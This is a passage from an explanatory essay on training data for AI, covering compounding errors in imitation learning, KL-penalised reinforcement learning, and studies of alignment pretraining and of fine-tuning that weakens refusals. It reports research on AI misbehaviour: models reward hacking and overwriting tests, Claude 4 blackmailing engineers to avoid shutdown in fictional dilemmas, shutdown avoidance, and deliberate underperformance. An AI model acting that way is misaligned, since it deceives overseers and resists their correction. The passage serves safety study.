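A system can learn the right rule and still make small errors in following it. If it acts in steps, each error changes its next input, and a few in a row can lead it into unfamiliar situations, as when the car drifts onto the verge.

### Teaching a van to recover

Dean Pomerleau dealt with this problem around 1990, when he trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and chose a steering direction. It learned by copying a person who drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* identifies two weaknesses in this method. The driver kept to the centre of the road, so the network had no examples of how to return from the edge. On a long straight stretch, it also received so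 many similar images that it could lose its ability to take bends.

Pomerleau used software to create off-centre images, so the driver didn't have to swerve. The software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, which produced 14 more images in which the van seemed to be off centre. It also adjusted the steering direction for each one. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes rotating the images as well, and choosing the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. The trained network drove for up to half a mile at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Neither paper compares it with a network trained without the extra images, so we don't know how much they helped.

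In the extra images the van is in a bad position but the steering is correct, so whether they count as good examples depends on what the filter checks. A filter that keeps only drives that stayed near the centre would exclude them, while one that checks each steering action would include them.

Pomerleau could create these examples because he could use simple geometry to predict what a camera would see half a metre to the left, but there is no formula for what a customer will write after the shop's model has promised a refund that doesn't exist.

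### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

If a system makes an error on 0.1 per cent of steps, the chance of at least one error over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. How much this matters depends on whether the system recovers from an error.

| Steps | Chance of at least one error | Average bad steps if it recovers at once | Average bad steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
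| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 | 368 |

Doubling a task's length from 100 to 200 steps doubles the number of bad steps if the system recovers at once from each mistake. If it never recovers, the number almost quadruples, because the system has more chances to make a mistake and more steps remaining after it makes one.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell turned this into a general bound, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate:

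learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε is the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert meets. The chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path is at most Tε, and leaving it adds at most T to the total penalty, so the expected extra penalty is at most T²ε. In some problems the penalty does grow this fast, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. A developer who tests a driving system only on recordings of good drivers measures ε but learns nothing about how the system behaves once it has drifted onto the roadside.

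### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only in proportion to T:

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

In this formula, ε is the error rate in the situations that the *learner* meets. The new quantity, u, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert driver could always undo a mistake at a cost of 5, then with an error rate of 0.1 per cent over 1,000 steps, the extra cost is at most 5, whereas T²ε is 1,000. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, no expert can undo it, and u may be as large as T.

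To use this bound, the learner needs a low error rate in situations of its own making. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that aims for this:

1. Record the expert and train a first version of the learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
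4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from a human expert, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples in each round. Its driver almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

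In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, a position in which it had never seen the expert. More recordings of the expert did not help here either. The player trained with DAgger got stuck in the early rounds, received the right moves for those positions, and learned to free itself.

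Every action in DAgger's training set comes from the expert, so the method is compatible with training only on good actions. But the training set must include bad situations, which a filter for successful runs tends to remove. DAgger also requires an expert who will answer thousands of questions, and a learner that can make mistakes safely, which is possible for a kart that falls off its track but not for a car on a motorway.

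### When longer tasks are no harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the T² bound suggests. They study training with the usual logarithmic loss, which is how developers train language models. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expert's reward − learner's reward ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

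R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses between, and n is the number of recorded runs. The number of steps does not appear in the bound, so with a million candidates, 10,000 runs and δ at 5 per cent, the learner loses at most 1.4 per cent of the maximum reward whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000. If every step can earn a point, R grows with the length of the run, so the loss in points grows in proportion to the length, not to its square.

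The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the expert are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same on the expert's runs as on the learner's. A disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most R.

Suppose the learner departs from the expert in 1 per cent of 1,000-step runs, with one point available per step. It loses at most 10 points per run on average. If it errs at every step of those runs, its error rate per step, ε, is 1 per cent, and the older bound, T²ε, is 10,000 points, ten times the number available. The older bound holds but is loose, because ε is the same whether the errors are bunched in a few runs or scattered over many.

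The new guarantee holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates and the set of candidates doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. A single network that chooses every action can satisfy the second condition. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, the loss can again grow with the square of the length, and asking the expert helps again. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the guarantee improves more slowly with data, so quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the possible loss instead of quartering it.

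Foster and colleagues also describe a two-step task where asking the expert helps for another reason. The expert's first move is very complicated and hard to copy, but a mistake in it is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger can learn the correction quickly, while a learner that has only the recordings must master the first move.

In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer tasks did not significantly increase the learner's shortfall. However, the experts were neural networks, and each learner had the same design as its expert. This guaranteed the first condition, that the learner can represent the expert exactly. Nobody can be sure that a network can do this when the expert is a human driver.

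### When small errors grow exponentially

A robot arm chooses its movements from a continuous range, so it almost never copies the expert exactly and may be off by a hundredth of a degree at every step. A proof based on the chance of exact agreement therefore gives no useful guarantee. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, whatever method the learner applies to the recordings.

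A simple example conveys the idea. Let x be the arm's distance from its intended path, in millimetres, and let u be the correction it makes:

next x = ±1.1x + u

The sign is always plus or always minus, and the learner doesn't know which. The expert knows the sign and never leaves the path, so x is always zero in the recordings, and they look the same for either sign. Close to the path, any smooth rule for choosing u is roughly a constant k times x. Each step then multiplies the error by k + 1.1 if the sign is plus, or by k − 1.1 if it is minus. Whatever k is, at least one of these multipliers has a size of 1.1 or more. If the sign is the one that gives that multiplier, an error of 1 millimetre grows to almost 14 metres in 100 steps, unless something stops the arm first.

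The arm in this example would drift even without a controller. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues covers systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance, which makes it more surprising. They construct two such systems whose experts produce identical recordings, and show that a smooth imitator of those recordings must destabilise one of the two systems. The error can grow by 5 per cent a step, up to a limit, which amounts to a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. For systems that don't settle by themselves, they prove that errors can double at every step whatever kind of policy is used.

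The two papers don't contradict each other, because Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can come close to matching the expert exactly over whole runs, while Simchowitz and colleagues show what can happen when each action can only be near the expert's. The walking figure that Foster and colleagues tested had continuous movements, and it did no worse on longer runs. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove only that some systems are hard to imitate, and a walking gait may pass through enough different positions to show the learner how to correct itself.

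For systems that settle by themselves, a more complicated policy can help. A policy with memory can compare the arm's last two positions and work out the sign. Robot developers already use two other techniques for different reasons. *Action chunking* commits the robot to several movements before it looks again, and a *diffusion policy* generates movements the way diffusion models generate images.

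When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard systems, errors compounded badly under plain behaviour cloning. A diffusion policy did better, especially when run in chunks of four or eight movements. Random movements eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settles unless it is disturbed in a harmful way. During training, the cloned policy's error on fresh expert recordings fell while its error in use rose, so a developer who tracked only the error on recordings would have thought the policy was improving.

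Better data can also solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning largely avoids compounding errors if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of positions and the expert steadies the system. One way to get that range is to add small random disturbances during the demonstrations, so that the recordings include the expert's corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies, arguing that a different learning procedure alone cannot prevent errors from growing exponentially. A developer who keeps only smooth demonstrations may therefore be discarding the most useful part of the data.

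### Long texts

A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so it can match its examples exactly, which makes the milder results more relevant to it. Still, when Foster and colleagues trained small models to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the models fell further behind the expert as the sequences got longer. The researchers attribute this to the task itself, since longer sequences need a more complicated policy. The expert network's weights also grew with length, which fits this explanation.

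A slip in a text can also persist because the model's output becomes part of its input. Suppose a model writes a row of identical digits by copying the previous digit, and miscopies one in a thousand. After a slip, it keeps copying the wrong digit until it slips again. In a row of 100 digits, an average of 4.7 will be wrong, compared with 0.1 if each slip affected only one digit. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen with the same formula, in which the number of errors at first grows with the square of the length. A model that calls a character by the wrong name halfway through a story could keep doing so for a similar reason.

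Unlike the digit copier, a language model can read everything it has written, so it could detect the mistake. Whether it then corrects the mistake depends partly on whether its training data contains corrections. If the shop deletes every exchange in which a clerk made a false promise, it also deletes the letters in which clerks apologised and put things right.

Some arithmetic suggests how much those letters could help. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability p in each sentence and, once wrong, recovers with probability q in each later sentence. In a long text, the share of sentences on the wrong track approaches p/(p + q). If p is 0.1 per cent, that share approaches 100 per cent when q is zero, about 1 per cent when q is 10 per cent, and about 0.2 per cent when q is 50 per cent.

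A developer can teach recovery by putting a bad beginning in the model's input and training the model only on a good continuation. For example, the input could contain the false promise and the customer's claim, and the target could be an honest apology. The model should read the false promise without learning to produce it, as in the version of token filtering where the model sees unwanted words only as context. This method is close to DAgger if the bad beginnings come from the model itself and a person writes the continuations.

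Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on the simple task of recognising handwritten words one letter at a time. A program that ignored the previous letter got 82 per cent of letters right. A program that used the previous letter, and always saw the correct one in training, got 83.6 per cent. Training that program on its own guesses with DAgger raised its score to 85.5 per cent. A modest gain is to be expected, because most of the input was a picture that the program's errors could not change. A chatbot's errors affect far more of what it reads next. But training on recovery covers only the kinds of bad beginning that somebody includes. A model that learns to withdraw a false promise of a refund may still defend a false delivery date.

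### Optimising against an imitator

So far the learner has reached unfamiliar situations by accident, but reinforcement learning can push it towards them if they earn more reward. Developers often start from a model trained to imitate people, then train it to earn reward while penalising it for moving too far from the original. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and hope that a model that stays close to an imitator of decent people will behave decently. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue that this can fail even if the people in the training data were entirely trustworthy.

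Part of the problem is that a model can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to the people it imitates, while the model is far from those people. Suppose trusted people never send a certain email, an imperfect imitator sends it 0.5 per cent of the time, and the final model does the same. The people's divergence from the imitator is about 0.005 nats, and the final model's divergence from the imitator is zero. But the final model's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes sends an email they never send.

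The final model can then make the email much more likely. Raising the probability of an action from q to 1 takes ln(1/q) nats, so with a budget of 10 nats, the model can always take an action that the imitator would take only once in 22,000 times.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the people it copies and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some new event, such as the first power cut, and then predicts that people will pursue the reward by any means. Both fit the training data equally well, because the event has never happened. If the second hypothesis's program is 30 bits longer, it has about a billionth of the first's weight. After the power cut, a reward-seeking model can follow the second hypothesis for as long as it likes, and its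 total divergence from the imitator will be only about 30 bits, or 21 nats.

More data rules out some events as triggers, because they have now happened, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. So even as the training data grows, a developer can't safely loosen the budget by much.

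They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the researchers trained an agent to play the teacher, rewarding it when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in total. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to produce no text. The student then produced none either, and an empty reply scored 0.5, halfway between negative and positive.

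The agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor total divergence rather than the average per token. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent.

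The theorem may not describe real systems. No computer can run the ideal imitator, and a neural network may not retain such strange hypotheses. The theorem also shows only that there is a reward-seeking policy with a small penalty for departing from the imitator, and ordinary training might not find it. Such a policy is harmful only if the reward is flawed enough that near-perfect scores require bad behaviour. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple, unnatural pattern while incurring little penalty. It does not test whether reward-seeking policies are simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the ideal imitator is still relevant, even though no computer can run it, because it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose systems are getting better at reasoning.

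They don't recommend giving up the divergence penalty, which rules out any action the imitator gives a probability of exactly zero, under any finite budget. They propose a more pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found among the plausible hypotheses. Suppose three hypotheses give replying a probability of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and waiting 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The pessimistic imitator replies with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

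If the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. A model that stays within a given budget of this imitator is therefore also within that budget of the people. DAgger consults the expert after the learner has gone wrong, whereas this system would consult the trusted people before acting, and would do so less often over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and keeping a model this close to human behaviour could also prevent it from doing much better than people.

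## How far a trained tendency reaches and how long it lasts

Developers usually teach a model good behaviour in a limited set of situations and then train it further for other purposes. The shop might teach politeness with letters about late parcels and later fine-tune the model on product descriptions. The *reach* of a tendency is how well it holds on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. If the model is polite about late parcels but rude about a broken teapot, its politeness lacks reach. *Persistence* is how well a tendency survives further training, and the model's politeness lacks it if the model is rude about late parcels again after the fine-tuning.

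A developer measures reach by keeping the model fixed and changing the test, moving from late parcels to teapots to a job in which the model issues refunds itself. The developer measures persistence by keeping the test fixed and training the model further. Both measurements need a comparison model that never had the politeness training. Suppose the trained model is polite in 95 per cent of its replies and the comparison model in 70 per cent. After both get the same further training, the trained model scores 90 per cent and the comparison model 88 per cent. The trained model is still polite, but only 2 points of the original 25-point difference remain, because the later training alone made the comparison model almost as polite.

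A model trained without a body of facts can still lack that knowledge after extensive further training. A model's tendencies are easier to change, and much of the recent evidence about them comes from experiments with text about AI.

### Behaving as the training text describes

Pretraining data contains many descriptions of AI systems, and in novels and safety research these systems often deceive people or resist control. A model told that it is an AI assistant predicts what such an assistant would do, partly from these descriptions, and so may act like the systems described. Researchers call this possible result *self-fulfilling misalignment*. If this hypothesis is right, a filter that removes bad behaviour from the training data may also need to remove accurate and disapproving accounts of it.

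In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a version of this hypothesis at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude often reward hacks and the other a world in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that could lead them to cut corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone.

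In the largest model, reward hacking rose from a baseline of 4.7 per cent to 9.1 per cent after the first set and fell to 3.5 per cent after the second. The corresponding figures for Claude Haiku, a smaller model, were 4.1, 7.2 and 2.9 per cent. But one model did not hack more after the first set, and the smallest did not hack less after the second. The effect also extended to other kinds of task. After light training that rewarded only the format of its answers, the Haiku model trained on text about hacking was more likely to agree with users' political views. It also tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for the baseline.

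Training closer to what Anthropic uses in production removed the extra test overwriting and nearly all the extra deception. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some may be noise. In another experiment, reward-seeking reasoning was very rare in every model after training for helpfulness. But when the researchers then rewarded hacking in a toy task, the models that had read about hacking adopted such reasoning much more than the others. A tendency that tests no longer detect can therefore still affect what a model learns next. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they used an unrealistically large amount of text on a single subject.

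### Four models trained from scratch

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by training language models from scratch. They first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action would help an AI system pursue its own goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown.

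Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources. For each one, the team generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI system in a similar situation chose the aligned action, and about as many in which it chose the misaligned one. The documents included news reports, lectures and film plots. The team generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

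Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more in midtraining. One model's data was filtered with a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data and removed most discussion of AI. Two others trained on all the ordinary data plus documents of one kind, which made up about 1 per cent of their training text.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
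|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI documents | 9% | 6% |

Restricting the training data changed the model's tendency, but adding good examples changed it far more. Tice and colleagues point out that the added documents often describe an AI system that considers a misaligned action and rejects it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI systems facing such decisions.

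The evidence that bad documents do harm is weaker. Choosing between the two actions at random would score 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model already had little overall preference. The documents about misaligned AI may only have removed a slight preference for the aligned action, and they had no effect on answers to the textbook questions. The drop from 40 to 6 per cent on those questions shows that the good documents affected more than the situations they described. This is still a modest test of reach, because the textbook questions have the same format and concern similar dangers.

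All four models then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 34 per cent of the article questions and the model trained with the aligned documents in 9 per cent. Even the model trained on text about misaligned AI did better than the unfiltered one, perhaps because exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

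Developers may not need to add such documents from the start. In a separate comparison of post-trained models, adding them only in the last 1 per cent of base training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2 per cent. Adding them throughout gave 13.2 per cent but used about ten times as much text. The documents lowered the models' average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and they did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and did not use reinforcement learning in post-training.

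### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested these documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Researchers made three versions from one pretrained model. They trained the first on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, about 340 million tokens, and the second on 230,000 documents about misaligned AI. The third skipped this stage.

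All three versions then had the same reasoning training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or exaggerate the effect of the documents. The three versions scored about the same on science and programming tests.

The alignment tests moved progressively further from the documents:

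- **Multiple-choice questions.** On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the versions finished in the expected order, with the one trained on aligned documents first and the one trained on misaligned documents last. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the textbook questions.
- **Chat.** Seven tests covered behaviour such as deception in real ChatGPT conversations, harmful advice and blackmail. The two versions trained on documents scored about the same on five of them. The aligned documents gave a better result on blackmail, while the misaligned documents gave a better result on a test of concern for human well-being.
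- **Agentic tasks.** Some tests looked for secret rule-breaking or deliberate underperformance. Others set impossible programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The version trained on aligned documents did best on two of the tests and worst on another, and the averages for the three versions did not differ significantly.

The documents' influence therefore didn't extend far. In both the chat and the agentic tests, the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents the model was trained on. Reinforcement learning mostly helped, since all the chat scores except the one for blackmail improved as training went on.

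In the chat tests, both versions trained on documents did at least as well as the version that skipped them. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures, of either kind, makes those failures more salient to a model, which then learns good behaviour more quickly during reinforcement learning. But the version that skipped the documents got no other text in place of those 340 million tokens, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of training on text about AI from that of training on more prose. A fourth version trained on documents about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have helped to separate the two. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may also have made the models better at recognising a test.

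OpenAI describes the results as early and preliminary. The researchers tried one collection of fictional scenarios at one point in training, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. The experiment also left out safety training, so if such documents work mainly by shaping what a model learns from later safety training, it could not have detected that effect.

### When later training points the other way

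Anthropic has reported better results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and principles that Anthropic wants Claude to have. In one experiment, this reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional dilemma from 65 to 19 per cent. They say the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

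Anthropic's documents explained principles as well as describing choices, and its usual reinforcement learning includes tasks that teach harmlessness. Either difference could explain why the effect lasted at Anthropic and faded at OpenAI. Anthropic also found that training a model on text about its rules before fine-tuning it on examples worked better than fine-tuning alone. This held on unfamiliar agentic tests with either 1,250 or 80,000 examples.

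*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later training can undo such an effect. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares work fairly among qualified crews, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules selected the same crew. When the rules later selected different crews, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A model trained on text about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

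The documents had determined which of two rules the model learned from ambiguous examples. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often in conversation.

The result is less surprising than Baines and colleagues say, because the figure of 2 per cent understates the evidence for the profit rule. The other 98 per cent of examples fit both rules equally well, so every example that distinguished the rules favoured the cheapest crew. Suppose the profit rule gives the answer in such an example 90 per cent of the time and the charter rule, by mistake, 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each example then multiplies the odds of the profit rule by 9, and all 164 together multiply them by more than 10¹⁵⁶.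 Hardly any earlier preference for the charter rule could outweigh that. The practical danger remains, because a developer could easily overlook 164 examples among 8,192.

The documents also had a limited effect on clauses that the later examples didn't demonstrate, even when those examples were all good. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Training the models first on documents about the whole charter raised GLM's compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 per cent. These gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a clerk applying them.

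The effect also depended on the later training method. In another model, training on text about the charter raised compliance by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning on similar tasks. When the researchers let the model reason before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. They ran most conditions once, in a simple invented setting, and say frontier developers may have better methods.

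Fine-tuning studies also suggest that training on descriptions changes a model less broadly than training on demonstrated attitudes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted politically. The shift weakened as questions moved further from politics, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. Training on factual documents about subjects such as factory farming changed the models' attitudes on closely related questions but not their behaviour on other tasks. In the emergent misalignment experiments described earlier, Li and colleagues likewise found that models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts further from the training data.

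Practising good behaviour may affect a model more broadly than reading about it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved OpenAI models on dozens of alignment tests, including some outside the subjects used in training. The gains also held up when adversaries used hostile prompts to try to make the models misbehave, though this doesn't by itself show that the gains would survive further training.

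### Where safety training has gaps

Pretraining gives a model far more abilities than safety training covers. The shop's model may be able to read Finnish, fill in forms and operate the refund system. If it has learned to refuse improper refunds only from English letters, it may still approve one requested in Finnish or entered in a spreadsheet, because it understands the request well enough to act on it. A less capable model would be safer here because it could not read the request. A model that gains new abilities without further safety training can therefore fail in new settings.

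Limited coverage is only one cause of such failures. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wei and others (2023) attributed them largely to a conflict between following instructions and staying safe. The two causes can combine, because a model trained to follow instructions everywhere but to refuse only in chat will tend to obey outside chat.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a gap of this kind in Claude 4. Nearly all its safety training consisted of conversations without software tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. But in fictional dilemmas where Claude 4 acted as an agent, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. The researchers considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. They rejected this explanation mainly because the behaviour became rarer during reinforcement learning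 and because better safety data reduced it.

The researchers think that in situations its safety training didn't cover, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AI systems in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The success of better safety data is weaker evidence, because the data could have helped even if the explanation were wrong.

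Developers can broaden the training set with more kinds of decision and more varied settings for each, but they can't cover every combination. If situations differ in ten respects, with five possibilities for each, there are almost 10 million combinations, and 10,000 examples cover about 0.1 per cent of them. Variety can still teach a model which features don't matter. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to their chat-based safety tasks and varied the system prompts. The tools weren't useful for the tasks, but training with them substantially reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests.

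Training only on good examples from the difficult situations themselves had a limited effect at first. The researchers generated scenarios similar to their tests, in which Claude had an unethical way to reach its goal, and kept about 10,000 responses that did not take it. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on these responses reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to only 15 per cent. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses also explained why Claude should resist the unethical option, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

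In another dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave careful advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and gave better results on a broader assessment of behaviour. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

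Broadening the data therefore seems worthwhile, especially if the new examples include reasons. But adding situations that closely resemble a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Anthropic also lost a useful test, because a low score was no longer good evidence of how the model behaved elsewhere.

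### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Later training can weaken a good tendency even when it contains nothing bad. An image generator became less safe after fine-tuning on safe pictures, and language models can become less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 on school mathematics problems. Its rate of harmful responses to requests designed to get round its safety training rose from 10.5 to 22.9 per cent.

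Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in Llama 3's internal activity. They found one direction that distinguished harmful from harmless requests and another that distinguished complying from refusing. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers, the model still separated the two kinds of request clearly, but its activity had shifted towards compliance. The two directions were almost at right angles in the middle layers, so activity could shift along one without shifting much along the other.

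We would expect this if the examples fit more than one rule. When every example shows an assistant helping with a harmless request, the data fits "help with harmless requests" and "help with every request" equally well.

One remedy is *replay*, which mixes some of the earlier safety training into the new data. Most developers don't publish their safety data, so Fang and colleagues had each model generate its own by writing risky requests and answering them. A second model helped find and correct unsafe answers. These examples made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data. The table compares replay with two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. It gives the rate of harmful responses, averaged over fine-tuning on five tasks.

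| Model | No safety data | With Aegis | With BeaverTails | With the model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse, so data designed for safety research can still be unsuitable for a particular model. OLMo 2's original safety data is public, and replaying it gave a rate of 0.60 per cent, about the same as replaying the model's own examples. Replay usually lowered accuracy on the new task by less than one percentage point, but Mistral's accuracy fell by about nine points on a test of resolving pronouns.

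Replay improved the models' original behaviour as well as preserving it. On the requests where Llama 3 started at 10.5 per cent, its rate fell below 1 per cent. The corrected answers probably explain much of this, because they taught the model to refuse requests it had previously accepted. Fang and colleagues found that correcting unsafe answers worked better than discarding them.

Developers can also select the new data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues score each example by how far it would push the model towards compliance, then remove the highest-scoring ones. They report that this preserves refusals better, and that open-ended questions with long answers tend to weaken refusals the most. A developer who wants a model to write long, helpful answers would therefore lose some of the most useful examples.

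Safety training during pretraining might make a model's safe behaviour less likely to erode later. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compares models with 1.7 billion parameters, each pretrained on 600 billion tokens. The models trained only on safe text until the researchers added harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of refusals. They added these at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or never.

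In ordinary use, the base model trained only on safe text from the start was the least safe, and those that switched to it after 20 or 60 per cent of training were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that switched after 20 per cent kept its safety best. The researchers suggest that a model learns safety more deeply once it has a general grasp of language, but they did not test this explanation. Models that switched earlier were also trained on more safety data, but the amount alone can't explain why the model that started with safe text was not the safest.

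The model trained on safe text alone may have done poorly because its pretraining data lacked explanations of why some content is harmful, or because the data lacked refusals. The experiment does not separate these two causes. The best time to start also depended on how the researchers used the finished model. Starting at the beginning worked best when they labelled harmful text during pretraining and then used the label to steer the model away from unsafe answers.

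## Leaving bad examples out or keeping them with labels

Labelling harmful text is an alternative to restriction because the developer keeps the text in the training data. The shop can delete its twenty rude replies, or it can keep them, label them "bad" and the other eighty "good", and ask the trained model for a good reply.

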